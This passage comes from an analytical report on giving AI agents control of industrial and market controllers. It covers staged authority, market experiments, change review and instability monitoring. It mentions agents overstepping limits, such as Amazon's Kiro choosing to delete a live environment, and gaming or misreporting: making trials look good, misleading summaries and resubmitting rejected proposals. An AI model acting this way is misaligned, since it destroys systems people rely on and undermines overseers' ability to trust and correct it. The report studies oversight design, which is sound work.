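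Storing chilled water extends the time. A tank holding 100 cubic metres that can warm by 5 °C absorbs about 580 kWh, enough to cool the room for almost an hour if the pumps and fans keep running. But stored heat makes mistakes take longer to appear. It can also make the results of a short trial look too good, because an agent that lets a building warm up saves energy immediately and leaves the heat for the next controller to remove.

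A cooling plant's fallback controller can also overcool to be safe, because running extra chillers wastes electricity but rarely harms anything in the short term. A power grid has no such option, because both too much and too little generation disturb the frequency. Stopping a trading algorithm can leave a firm holding a position that loses money.

Google's safeguards would need changes in a faster control loop. The agent in the chiller trials had up to a minute to make each decision. In failures as fast as Knight Capital's or the Iberian blackout, an operator would be too slow to switch the agent off, so the handover to conventional control would have to be automatic. Alternate-day trials are also less informative in a market, where rivals may react to the controller.

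### A ladder from testing to control

These projects suggest an order in which an agent can gain authority. The thresholds below are examples for a plant where decisions are made every five minutes, and each operator would need to set them from the plant's records.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving up | Condition for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Run on past data or a simulator | Predicts the correct direction of every effect on an agreed list | Not applicable |
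| Shadow mode | Make proposals that nobody applies | Four weeks with no proposal outside the hard limits | A retrained model fails an offline test |
| Advice | Make proposals that an operator applies or rejects | After 200 applied proposals, 95% of temperatures are within 0.5 °C of the prediction | Fewer than 90% are within 0.5 °C in any week |
| Bounded control | Change a few settings on some units within a narrow range, on alternate days | Over three months, no more violations than the existing controller, and a 95% confidence interval for whole-plant savings that lies above zero | Any breach of a hard limit, a missing or invalid proposal, or two sensors that differ by more than 1 °C |
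| Wider control | Control more units or use a wider range, with one extension at a time | Each extension passes the same three-month test | The same triggers, or no measurable saving in a quarterly comparison |

Shadow mode tests whether the AI's proposals respect the limits, but not how they would affect the plant, because only the existing controller's actions take effect. The early models in the chiller trials could have predicted accurately enough to pass a shadow test while ignoring the settings they proposed. The advice stage is therefore the first to test how proposals affect the plant, although operators may apply only those that already look safe to them.

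No practical trial can rule out rare failures. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 13 a year. Showing that it is below one a year, at the same confidence, would take about three years without a violation. A good record can justify giving the AI more authority within the hard limits, but it does not justify removing those limits.

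Passing a test in autumn also doesn't show that the agent can handle a heatwave. The operator can restrict the agent to the range of weather and load in which it has passed, and return control to the existing controller outside that range. In the chiller trials, savings were smallest in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment had little spare capacity, so taking control back at those times would sacrifice little of the savings.

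An AI agent should lose control of a plant faster than it gains it. In the chiller trials, control returned automatically to the existing rules if the agent broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Only a person could turn AI control back on. This manual step prevents a faulty sensor from switching the plant back and forth between two controllers. False health checks caused this kind of switching in AWS's load balancers.

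## How can a change to prices or ad spending be tried on part of a market?

Two advertisers in the same auctions affect each other, because every ad slot that one wins is a slot the other loses. Cooling plants don't have this problem and can run different controllers independently. Software companies often try a change on about 1% of traffic first, but for a pacing or pricing rule, that trial can produce a wrong result even when it is run correctly.

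### How pacing and pricing controllers work

Microsoft's *Daily pacing* gives an example of the measurement used to pace ads. A campaign should show 2,000 ads by midnight and has shown 1,200 by 8 PM. It showed 25 in the last 15 minutes, and at that rate it will show only 400 more by midnight, leaving it 400 short. Microsoft's system makes this check about every 15 minutes and adjusts the pacing if needed.

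Designs differ in what they adjust. LinkedIn's early system, described in *Budget pacing for targeted online advertisements at LinkedIn* (2014), used traffic patterns to keep successful campaigns from spending their budgets early and dropping out of the auctions. *Smart Fast Finish* (Garg, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system aimed to spend each budget in 22 hours and removed all pacing for the last two hours if money was left. It slowed a campaign by throttling, or entering it in only a random share of the auctions. In Chen's version, the software lowers that share by a fixed step, such as 10%, when the campaign is ahead of schedule and raises it when the campaign is behind.

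Throttling skips cheap and expensive auctions alike, whereas a lower bid loses mainly the expensive ones. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Bidding Agent Design in the LinkedIn Ad Marketplace*, therefore prefer to lower the bids. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, their agent bids the ad slot's value divided by a number $\lambda$. One of their update rules is

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\varepsilon\,(S_t-B/T)$$

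where $S_t$ is the spending on one opportunity, $B/T$ is the budget per opportunity and $\varepsilon$ is the step size. Overspending raises $\lambda$ and so lowers the next bid, much as a PID controller's integral term would. Gao and colleagues add that the starting value of $\lambda$ affects price stability across the whole marketplace.

Karlsson, in *Multivariable feedback control for multi-constraint optimization in online advertising*, adds a limit on the average cost per sale. An inner loop adjusts the bid every few minutes to spend the day's budget, and an outer loop resets that budget once a day to keep costs within the limit. Sales can follow an ad by several days, so the outer controller applies a similar delay to the spending figures before comparing them with sales. Karlsson proves that the outer loop is stable under certain conditions, assuming the inner loop spends its budget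 exactly, and tests the design in simulation.

A pricing controller measures sales, stock or waiting customers instead of ad spending. For example, a ride-hailing service can raise its price when requests exceed available drivers, which discourages some riders and attracts more drivers.

### A gain that disappears at full scale

Suppose 1,000 identical campaigns compete for 80,000 ad slots a day at $1 each. Every campaign has a $100 budget, wins 80 slots and leaves $20 unspent. A new pacing rule bids more aggressively, so a campaign using it wins 20% more slots than one without it. The number of slots stays the same.

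| Share of campaigns with the new rule | Slots per campaign with it | Slots per campaign without it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.8 | 79.8 | 80 |
| 10% | 94.1 | 78.4 | 80 |
| 50% | 87.3 | 72.7 | 80 |
| 100% | 80 | – | 80 |

In the 1% trial, the ten treated campaigns spend 20% more than the rest, and all of their combined extra $158 comes from the other 990. Each of those loses only 16 cents, too little to notice. Once every campaign has the rule, the gain is zero. In a real auction, the higher bids would probably also make advertisers pay more for the same slots.

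A larger trial does not remove the bias. The treated campaigns still appear 20% better when the treated share is 50%. But comparing trials of different sizes can reveal the bias. If the treated group's result falls as its share grows, for example from 95.8 to 87.3 slots, the groups are probably competing with each other.

Dividing users instead of campaigns can fail in the same way. Liu, Mao and Kang (2020), in *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design*, give the example of an advertiser who pays $20 per ad and already spends their full $100 budget. A better method of matching ads to users cannot increase that spending. But in a trial on half the users, the treated half might receive three of the five ads and appear to bring in 50% more than the other half. Trials on individual ads can also fail when the ads share a budget. Karlsson, in *Feedback-control based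 Hierarchical Multi-constraint Ad Campaign Optimization*, describes orders made up of several ad lines whose budgets may add up to more than the order's total, so a trial on one line could draw money from the others.

In ride-hailing, riders share the same drivers. Suppose 200 people open the app, 60% of them request a ride, and 100 drivers are free. A discount for half the people raises their request rate to 80%, so the service receives 80 discounted requests and 60 at full price. If drivers accept requests at random, the discounted group gets 57 rides and the other group gets 43. The discount seems to increase rides by a third, but the total is 100 with or without it, so a discount for everyone would only reduce revenue.

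An AI agent that relied on such trials could repeat the mistake many times. Suppose it made its pacing rule 20% more aggressive, saw the treated group do better, applied the rule everywhere and started again. After ten rounds, its campaigns would be about six times as aggressive and would still win 80 slots each.

### Splitting every budget

LinkedIn's remedy is to run two separate markets. Liu and colleagues divide users at random into two halves and give every campaign half of its budget in each. One half uses the old rule and the other uses the new one, and each has its own spending records and controllers. In the example above, each half has 40,000 slots and every campaign wins 40 of them, so the trial correctly shows no gain.

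The method assumes that a smaller market behaves like the full one. At a 1% split, each campaign would have $1 to spend and would win less than one slot a day, which is too little for a pacing controller to work with. The proof that the method is unbiased covers an even split, so half the market has to take part.

Splitting a market can also hide instability. If an extra cent on the bid adds $10 of spending in the full market, it adds about $5 in half the market. With a one-interval reporting delay, a controller with $k=0.12$ is then stable in the trial, where $kg=0.6$, but unstable at full scale, where $kg=1.2$. Chen's advice to divide the error by the target spending avoids this problem, because the trial's target is halved too.

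Liu and colleagues report large benefits from budget-split trials in two live marketplaces. When a budget-split trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a trial that divided campaigns between the rules had a 5% chance in one marketplace and a 12% chance in the other. Trials that alternated the rules over time had about a 5% chance, no better than the false-alarm rate. Ignoring interference typically led to "one to two times overestimation" of an effect, assuming the budget-split result was correct. Budget splitting requires changes to the ad server and buyers whose budgets can be divided, and Liu and colleagues had not yet extended it to several independent experiments at once.

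DoorDash, a delivery company, used a budget split in 2025 work on ad campaigns that overspend. Its advertisers pay when a customer orders, so charges keep arriving after the ads stop. Like LinkedIn's early system, DoorDash's ended the day with a burst of unpaced spending. DoorDash tested a feature that starts this burst later for campaigns that have tended to overspend. In a one-week trial, average overspending fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that statistical significance is hard to reach with so few advertisers.

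The feature also had a feedback problem. With the paper's example settings, a campaign that has overspent by 25% starts its burst at about 10 PM, and one that has overspent by 5% starts at about 8:54 PM. A late start reduces overspending, which improves the campaign's record and moves the start earlier, so the overspending returns. This is a correction based on old data, like a bid that reacts to late click reports, although Garg and colleagues call it positive feedback. Their fix lets the start time move only later until a periodic reset. That stops the swings, but a few unusual days can leave the start too late for the rest of the period. If the spending record covers six months, as in one of their examples, a one-week trial cannot show whether the start time settles.

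### Alternating the rules over time

A switchback experiment alternates the whole market between the current rule and the new one. The two rules never run at the same time, so they don't compete directly, but each period still affects the next because budgets have been spent, drivers have moved, and clicks on earlier ads are still arriving.

Suppose sales approach their new level exponentially after each switch, with time constant $\tau$, and the rules strictly alternate in periods of length $L$. The measured difference between the rules is then the true difference multiplied by

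$$1-\frac{2\tau}{L}\tanh\frac{L}{2\tau}$$

where tanh is a function that approaches 1 as the periods get longer.

| Length of each period | Share of the true effect measured |
|---|---|
| 1 time constant | 8% |
| 2 time constants | 24% |
| 4 time constants | 52% |
| 10 time constants | 80% |
| 10 time constants, with the first 4 discarded | 99% |

Each period has to be longer than the settling time, and measurement should begin only after the loop has settled, because an average over the whole period includes the slow start. Choosing the rule for each period at random reduces the resulting bias, but a trial that averaged over whole periods of four time constants would still measure only about 75% of the effect.

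Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, studied systems in which the effects of past conditions fade at a steady exponential rate. With a standard design, halving the error takes a trial about eight times as long, compared with four times if nothing carries over between periods. Discarding data from the start of each period avoids most of that extra time. If engineers don't know how long the effects last, *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of experiments to find out.

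Long periods leave few comparisons. In Karlsson's simulation, about 98% of the sales from an ad arrive within eight days. Two-week periods would allow for that delay, but a 12-week trial would have only six. With three periods for each rule, there are 20 possible orders, so even if every period with the new rule beat every period with the old one, the chance of that happening by luck would be 5%. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that such trials can produce many observations from few independent assignments. Its main test also assumes that people do not anticipate the next switch, which is doubtful for prices if customers learn to wait for lower ones.

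Switching between rules can also hide a slow instability. Suppose swings grow by 4% per interval under the new rule and shrink by 10.6% under the old one. If the trial alternates ten intervals of each, a swing grows by about half under the new rule, then shrinks by about two-thirds under the old one. The swings would fade over the trial as a whole but grow without limit if the company adopted the new rule permanently. Detecting this requires at least one long, closely watched run without switching.

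### Trials by region

A regional trial applies the new rule to everyone in some cities and leaves the other cities unchanged. All the controllers in a trial city then react to one another under the same rule, so the trial can reveal interactions that would not appear if the rule were applied to a scattered 1% of campaigns. It can also run for months without switching between the old and new rules.

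The trial is valid only if there is little movement between regions. If a higher price draws 50 drivers from one city to another, comparing the two cities shows a difference of 100 drivers, because one gained 50 and the other lost 50, although the total has not changed. National ad budgets can move between regions in the same way. Liu and colleagues consider it often infeasible to form groups that don't affect each other.

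Regions are also few, and they differ. Engineers can pair similar cities and toss a coin to decide which city in each pair gets the new rule. Five pairs give 32 possible assignments, so the p-value of a one-sided test can't be lower than 1/32, or about 3%.

The results of a price trial also depend on how rivals outside the experiment respond. A one-week price rise may look profitable because rivals have not yet responded. In a longer trial, rivals' software may learn to follow the rise, making it look profitable partly because of coordination between sellers rather than the pricing rule alone.

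### Why instability can appear only at full scale

A partial trial can catch a controller that is unstable by itself. Apparaju and colleagues tested Snap's new pacing controller on a separate partition of live ad traffic and found that it oscillated. A controller that is stable alone can still become unstable when many others react to the same signal.

Suppose a ride-hailing company has a price controller in each of 100 city zones, and all of them react to the same citywide shortage of drivers, reported one interval late. Together, the old controllers correct 60% of the shortage per interval, while new, more responsive ones would correct 120%. This combined correction acts like $kg$ in the ad-pacing example, where the limit was 1.

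| Share of the total effect under the new rule | Combined correction | Change in the swings per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.606 | Shrink by 22% |
| 10% | 0.66 | Shrink by 19% |
| 50% | 0.90 | Shrink by 5% |
| 67% | 1.00 | Neither grow nor shrink |
| 100% | 1.20 | Grow by 10% |

The 1% trial looks almost the same as no trial, and even at half scale every disturbance still fades.

Bids can oscillate even without delay. Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, modelled programs that continuously adjust their bids, raising them while the value of the ads they win exceeds the cost and lowering them otherwise. In this model, which has no delay, two programs always settle but three can oscillate for ever, so a test with one rival is weak evidence about a market with many. Two bidders may also have more than one stable outcome, so restoring the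 old rule after a trial may not restore the old prices.

*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that similar markets can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until long-term prediction is impossible. When bidders update at separate times, two bidders and two items are enough to produce chaos if each adjustment is large. These proofs use constructed markets, so they do not show how common chaos is. Bidding does settle in other models. For example, *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) cites a proof that bidders with limited budgets converge if their expected spending meets a condition called strong monotonicity.

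Chaos would also undermine a budget-split trial, because the two halves could diverge even under the same rule. Engineers can check for this by first running the old rule in both halves and measuring the difference.

AI agents could create a scale effect by making the same change at once. If one agent raises the gain by 10% on controllers that provide 1% of the total correction, the total rises by 0.1%. If every advertiser uses an agent built on the same model and all the agents make that change, the total rises by 10%, enough to take a market from 0.95 to 1.045, past its limit. The problems at Snap and DoorDash came from conventional controllers designed by engineers, not from agents.

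### Setting the stages of a release

The size of each stage should depend on the controllers' share of the total effect, not on their number. If ten busy zones in the city centre provide half of the price response, changing those ten moves the combined correction from 0.60 to 0.90. Engineers can estimate each zone's share from small, deliberate price changes. In advertising, a campaign's share of spending is a rough estimate of its share of the effect.

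Each stage also gives information about the next. In the ride-hailing example, the combined correction equals the square of the fraction of a swing that remains after one interval. This correction is 0.60 before the release and 0.66 when the new rule provides 10% of the effect. At that rate, it reaches 1 when the new rule provides 67% of the effect, so engineers could predict this limit long before they reached it. However, an error of 0.01 in the measured fraction would move the predicted limit to 52% or 91%, so they should repeat the calculation at every stage and keep well below the result.

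The wait between stages must get longer as the market nears its limit. Before the release, a disturbance falls to 2% of its original size in about 15 intervals. At a share of 50%, this takes about 74 intervals, or 12 full swings. With updates every 15 minutes, a four-hour wait would be long enough at the start but miss most of the response at 50%. Where sales take days to arrive or demand follows a weekly pattern, the wait must also cover several of those delays or weekly cycles.

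Total spending and price changes need caps that neither the controller nor the agent can change. The price cap should limit the total change from the pre-trial price, because small steps add up. The spending cap should cover all the treated campaigns together and include charges that have not yet arrived. If late orders typically add 7%, as they did in DoorDash's control group, ads must stop when recorded spending reaches about $93 to keep the final bill near $100. Engineers should also mark every period in which a cap took effect, because a cap can make an unstable controller look stable.

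## Who reviews a change, and what can the reviewer catch?

Operators can't test a new setting on 1% of a chemical reactor's contents, so people review changes before they reach the process. Engineers call this procedure management of change, and a 1992 rule from OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, requires it at American plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals. The rule doesn't cover ad pacing or trading, but its distinction between adjusting a process and changing it is useful for any controller that an agent supervises.

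### What plants count as a change

The rule requires written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before any change, the employer must determine its technical basis, how it will affect safety and health, which operating procedures it alters, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before that part of the process starts up. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for one with the same specification.

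OSHA says in non-binding guidance that operators need to be free to adjust a process within established limits on pressure, temperature and flow. Any adjustment outside those limits needs a review. This makes sense because reviewers have already judged the permitted range, and an operator correcting a disturbance can't wait for approval.

The guidance counts revised computer programs and altered alarms and interlocks as changes. (An interlock blocks an unsafe action, such as starting a pump against a closed valve.) An agent could therefore usually move a setpoint within its limits without a review, but would need one to edit a limit, an alarm or the control logic. Gains are less clear, because the guidance doesn't mention them and limits on temperature and pressure don't bound them. A training list written under an OSHA grant, *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion*,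 covers controls and computerised systems and ends with anything that "feels" like a change, a standard under which a new gain needs a review.

The number of approvals needed depends on the risk. For a minor, well-understood change, OSHA's guidance allows one authorised person to review a checklist. For a complex change, it suggests a hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. *Detailed MOC Guidelines* recommends that every review include someone qualified in hazard analysis. Reviewing a new controller gain would also require a control engineer to judge whether the loop will be stable and an operator who knows what else the loop affects.

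OSHA warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes. It calls for a time limit on each temporary change and a check that the plant has returned to its original condition. An agent may replace each of its settings within minutes, so every change looks temporary, but nothing ensures that the settings return to their original values.

### An agent that adjusts all day

Exempting adjustments within limits from review works partly because operators make few of them. Suppose reviewers overlooked a hazard that affects one in 10,000 permitted combinations of settings. An operator trying five random combinations a day would encounter it about once every five and a half years, while an agent trying 288 a day would encounter it about once every 35 days. An agent that minimises cost could reach it sooner, because the cheapest settings often lie at the edge of the permitted range.

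Reviewing every proposal is not a realistic alternative. An agent that makes one proposal every five minutes makes 288 a day, which would take 14.4 hours to review at three minutes each. Ten such agents would need 144 hours of review a day, or 18 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Review would also delay each change by at least three minutes, and the measurements behind it would be old by the time it reached the controller. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Introduction to Management of Change* advises sites with many changes to write more specific procedures and assign more staff, but no plant could realistically assign enough staff to review every proposal.

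A reviewer who compares each proposal only with the current setting can also miss the cumulative effect of many small changes. Twenty separate increases of 5% multiply a gain by $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.65. If the loop started with a gain margin of 2, it becomes unstable at the fifteenth increase.

The agent can change too. The agent in the chiller trials retrained every day, and adding one line to the prompt changed how the distillation agent set its targets. A new model version or prompt can alter every later adjustment, so it needs the same review as a revised computer program.

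### Approving a range of settings

Reviewers can instead approve an envelope, a set of settings within which the agent may act without asking. For a gain, they can calculate its upper edge from the stability margin. Let $k_0$ be the gain at the last full review, $M$ the gain margin at that time, and $m$ the margin that engineers want to keep in reserve. The highest gain the agent may set is then

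$$k_{\max}=k_0\,\frac{M}{m}$$

With $M=3$ and $m=2$, the agent may raise the gain by up to 50%. Eight increases of 5% fit within that limit, and the ninth goes to a reviewer.

The lower edge of the envelope comes from the timing of the two layers. Suppose the loop's time constant is inversely proportional to its gain, and the agent is ten times slower than the loop at gain $k_0$. When the gain falls to $0.4k_0$, the agent is only four times slower than the loop, which is the minimum in Skogestad's rule. The envelope therefore runs from $0.4k_0$ to $1.5k_0$.

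Software should measure this cumulative limit from the setting at the last full review. If it measured from the previous day's setting, an agent could raise the gain by 20% a day and reach 3.6 times the original within a week without exceeding a 50% limit.

A cumulative limit doesn't restrict an agent that keeps moving a setting back and forth. An agent that raised a gain by 5% and then restored it, 144 times a day, would make 288 changes and end where it began. A change budget, such as 24 changes a day, would stop this after two hours. Once the agent uses up its budget, the controller keeps working with the last settings. As with dwell time, the rule should always allow a return to trusted settings.

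The envelope must be wide enough for reviewers to properly handle the requests that fall outside it. If an engineer has an hour a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes, the engineer can review only four requests, or 1.4% of the 288 daily proposals. If 5% of proposals fall outside the envelope, about 14 will need review each day, which would take 3.6 hours. The agent could work more slowly, or engineers could gather the evidence for a wider envelope, but shortening each review would defeat its purpose.

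A rejected proposal should stay rejected unless the evidence changes. If a reviewer wrongly approves a bad proposal 5% of the time, and each decision is independent, an agent that submits it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it approved at least once.

Approving an envelope is a much larger decision than approving one setting, because at 24 changes a day, an envelope that lasts 90 days allows up to 2,160 changes. That decision justifies days of analysis, several specialists and an expiry date.

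### AI-assisted changes at Amazon

Two disputed episodes at Amazon show what can happen when the tools for changing a live system outpace the checks on them. Both involved changes to software or its operation, rather than an agent tuning a controller.

The first incident took place at AWS in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a live system. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions as its operator, and the engineers did not need the second approval that AWS normally requires.

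Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The interruption affected only the service that shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. It was far smaller than the AWS outage of October 2025, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

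These accounts are largely compatible. A misconfigured role can explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Amazon doesn't say in its reply whether Kiro made that choice. A request for authorisation goes to the engineer already using the tool, so it can't replace a second person's review.

The Financial Times reported another outage involving a different Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in the company.

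*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail site in one week in March 2026, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. It is unclear from the published reports whether the deletion corrected a mistake or played down a problem.

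Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems let a user error spread too far, but by its own account the AI tool's advice contributed to the incident.

The reports also disagree about what Amazon changed afterwards.

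| Review rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Mandatory peer review for access to live AWS systems, after December 2025 | Confirmed by Amazon |
| Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | Reported by the Financial Times, denied by Amazon |
| A 90-day "code safety reset" with extra approvals for about 335 critical retail systems | Reported from internal documents; not addressed in Amazon's published correction |

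Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, gives both sides of the dispute over senior approval. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* says the reset covers critical code changes in general. If so, the reset could be consistent with Amazon's denial of new approval rules for engineers who work with AI tools.

The December episode is a reason to enforce the review rule for a supervisory agent through access permissions. A rule that a second person must approve each change has little effect if the agent inherits permissions that let it skip the step. According to Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security quoted in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026), Amazon now gives each agent its own identity. The logs then record that an agent acted on a person's behalf, and the agent can have narrower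 permissions than its operator.

### What a change record should contain

In the March incident, a second engineer who saw only the proposed action might also have approved it, because the flaw was in the outdated source the agent relied on. A reviewer therefore needs to see the agent's evidence along with the new setting.

The table shows a possible record for the ad-pacing example, in which an extra cent on the bid adds $10 of spending and reports arrive one interval late. The agent proposes to raise the gain $k$ from 0.05 to 0.06. A second campaign with a gain of 0.05 competes in the same auctions.

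| Item | Entry | What a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new settings | 0.04 at the last full review, 0.05 now, 0.06 proposed | A 20% step takes the total rise to 50% |
| Predicted response | After a $20 shortfall, the largest excess is $8.80 instead of $5, and the error stays within $2 after nine intervals instead of seven | The change makes the swings worse |
| Stability margin | Gain margin falls from 2 to 1.67, or from 1.24 to 1.03 if reports arrive another interval late | A small backlog would use up nearly all the margin |
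| Affected loops | With the second campaign's controller running, the margin falls from 1.11 to 1.01 | The pair is almost unstable |
| Rollback plan | Restore 0.05 if the error exceeds $10 for three intervals in a row; the on-call engineer can do this without the agent | Whether the trigger and the person are realistic |
| Agent's evidence | Seven days of spending data, no test signal, bid at its maximum for 30% of the time | The data say little about how the loop responds |

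The agent could truthfully argue that the higher gain corrects more of the shortfall on the first attempt, leaving $8 instead of $10. The predicted response shows that the same change makes later intervals worse. The margin for a single loop would also look acceptable if the second campaign were missing from the record.

For the same reason, the record should list other pending changes. If another reviewer approves the same increase for the second campaign, both gains become 0.06. Each change is stable by itself, but together they make the gap between the two campaigns' errors swing more widely each time, as in the earlier example.

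Separate software should calculate these figures, because an agent's summary can mislead, as it did in the servo-motor test. The software's predictions depend on assumptions about the plant, so the record has to include those assumptions. In this example, the proposed gain makes the loop unstable even without the second campaign if an extra cent adds more than $16.70 of spending.

OSHA's guidance suggests a form that states the purpose of the change, its duration if it is temporary, and the approvals. For an AI agent, it would be sensible to add the model version and the prompt, so investigators can later reproduce the agent's decision.

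### How reviewers behave over time

A good record helps only if someone reads it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated output too readily and stop checking it independently. Approval fatigue occurs when people get so many requests that they start approving them by habit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that both can weaken oversight long before a visible failure, and that reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need.

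Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tracked 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents submitted to open-source projects over seven months in 2025. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between each person's first and last tenth of reviews.

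In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not simply become more lenient about all code. The typical size of the agents' submissions stayed about the same, so easier work doesn't obviously explain the trend for agents' code. Meanwhile, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues.

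The study considers habit under a growing workload the most likely reason that reviewers' approvals rose and their comments fell, but its data don't establish this. The agents received updates during the study, and nobody measured whether their code improved. Better code would earn more approvals and fewer comments even from a reviewer who read every line, so the strong link between the two trends fits both explanations.

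A controlled test would mix proposals with known faults into the review queue and count how many the reviewer catches. A plant could do this continuously if separate software kept the test proposals from reaching the controller. Small samples would leave a lot of uncertainty. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 known faults, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 68% to 99%.

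Other warning signs are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether review time drops while the approval rate stays constant, or whether review time fails to rise as the agent's actions become more complex. Yu and colleagues suggest re-examining long runs of approvals. But if 95% of proposals are sound, even a perfect reviewer has a 36% chance of approving all of any given 20 consecutive proposals. Both papers recommend rotating reviewers, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that reviewers shouldn't benefit from the changes they approve.

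Companies that sell AI agents increasingly argue against reviewing every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft wants people to review only high-impact or uncertain actions. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* tells customers that routing every action through a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals". Brandwine says people who are repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions start well but are soon "doing a poor job". Hembree points out that Amazon has a commercial interest in this view, because human checkpoints slow down the agents it sells.

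The argument supports fewer and better reviews, not their removal. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires and found that sending every action for review was less safe than sending a selection. This result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. AWS introduced mandatory peer review after the December incident. An envelope enforced by software can handle routine changes, leaving people to review the few that need judgement.

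### AI systems as second reviewers

Boredom doesn't make an AI reviewer less careful at the 288th proposal, and companies have begun to sell AI review for software. Developers can now use AI to produce code faster than their colleagues can check it. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic launched a test version of a group of agents that review proposed code changes. About a week later, *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) described an AWS technique that combines AI with automated reasoning (the use of mathematical logic) to find rare bugs that the most advanced models miss.

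Both concern code, where a reviewer can read the whole change. But the effect of a new controller gain depends on a plant the reviewer knows only through measurements and a model. The closest evidence for controllers comes from the *OperAItor* experiment, which found no sign that a language-model judge made the simulated plant safer.

A second reviewer helps less if it misses the same bad changes as the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of bad changes. If their mistakes are independent, 1% get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of the bad changes that the first one missed, 5% get past both. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent, and reading the same outdated wiki, could repeat most of the agent's mistakes. A stability calculation or a direct reading from another sensor is a more independent check.

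A cautious design would let the AI reviewer hold a change for a person to review but never approve one outside the envelope. The other checks would still apply if the reviewer missed a fault. But a reviewer that wrongly held 5% of 288 proposals would send people about 14 extra cases a day, more than three times as many as the engineer with an hour to spare could review.

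## How is a bad change noticed and reversed?

Reviewers will approve some bad changes, so a plant also needs a way to detect and undo them. An alarm triggered by the size of the error can go off late. In the ad-pacing example with a two-interval delay, the swings in spending grow by 7.8% per interval. Swings that start at 1% of the target take about 31 intervals to reach 10%, although the loop is unstable throughout.

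### Early signs of instability

Several signs can reveal a bad change early. The error oscillates around zero at a regular period, and the oscillations die out more slowly than before, which engineers call falling damping. The actuator moves more without reducing the error and spends more time at its limits.

Power engineers express damping as a ratio $\zeta$. After one full cycle, the fraction of a swing that remains is

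$$e^{-2\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}$$

At a damping ratio of 5%, 73% of a swing remains after one cycle. At 3%, 83% remains, at 1%, 94% remains, and below zero the swing grows. NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, advises operators in its *Recommended Oscillation Analysis for Monitoring and Mitigation Reference Document* (2021) to investigate when damping is below 5%, and expects them to need corrective action below 3%. It tells them to check the estimate first, because bad data or an outside source of oscillation can make damping look low.

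The Iberian blackout shows why that check matters. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), sponsored by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, estimated damping at 1% or less in four periods that day, the first starting about 90 minutes before the collapse. EPRI calls the operators' countermeasures relatively ineffective, while ENTSO-E considers that they succeeded in damping the oscillations. The oscillations did die away, but they had returned several times that morning. One of EPRI's four periods covers the 12:03 oscillation, which Bialek traced to a faulty solar plant, so that estimate may be a poor measure of the grid's own damping. EPRI recommends measuring damping again after each correction to check that it worked.

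Signals based on the error can also miss a problem. In the earlier example of an adaptive controller with a biased sensor, the measured error kept shrinking while the gain climbed towards instability. A monitor should therefore also compare each gain with its stability limit.

### Counting large swings

Hägglund (1992), in *Disturbance Supervision in Feedback Loops*, proposed an oscillation detector that needs no tuning by the operator. Each time the error crosses zero, the detector starts a new sum of its absolute size:

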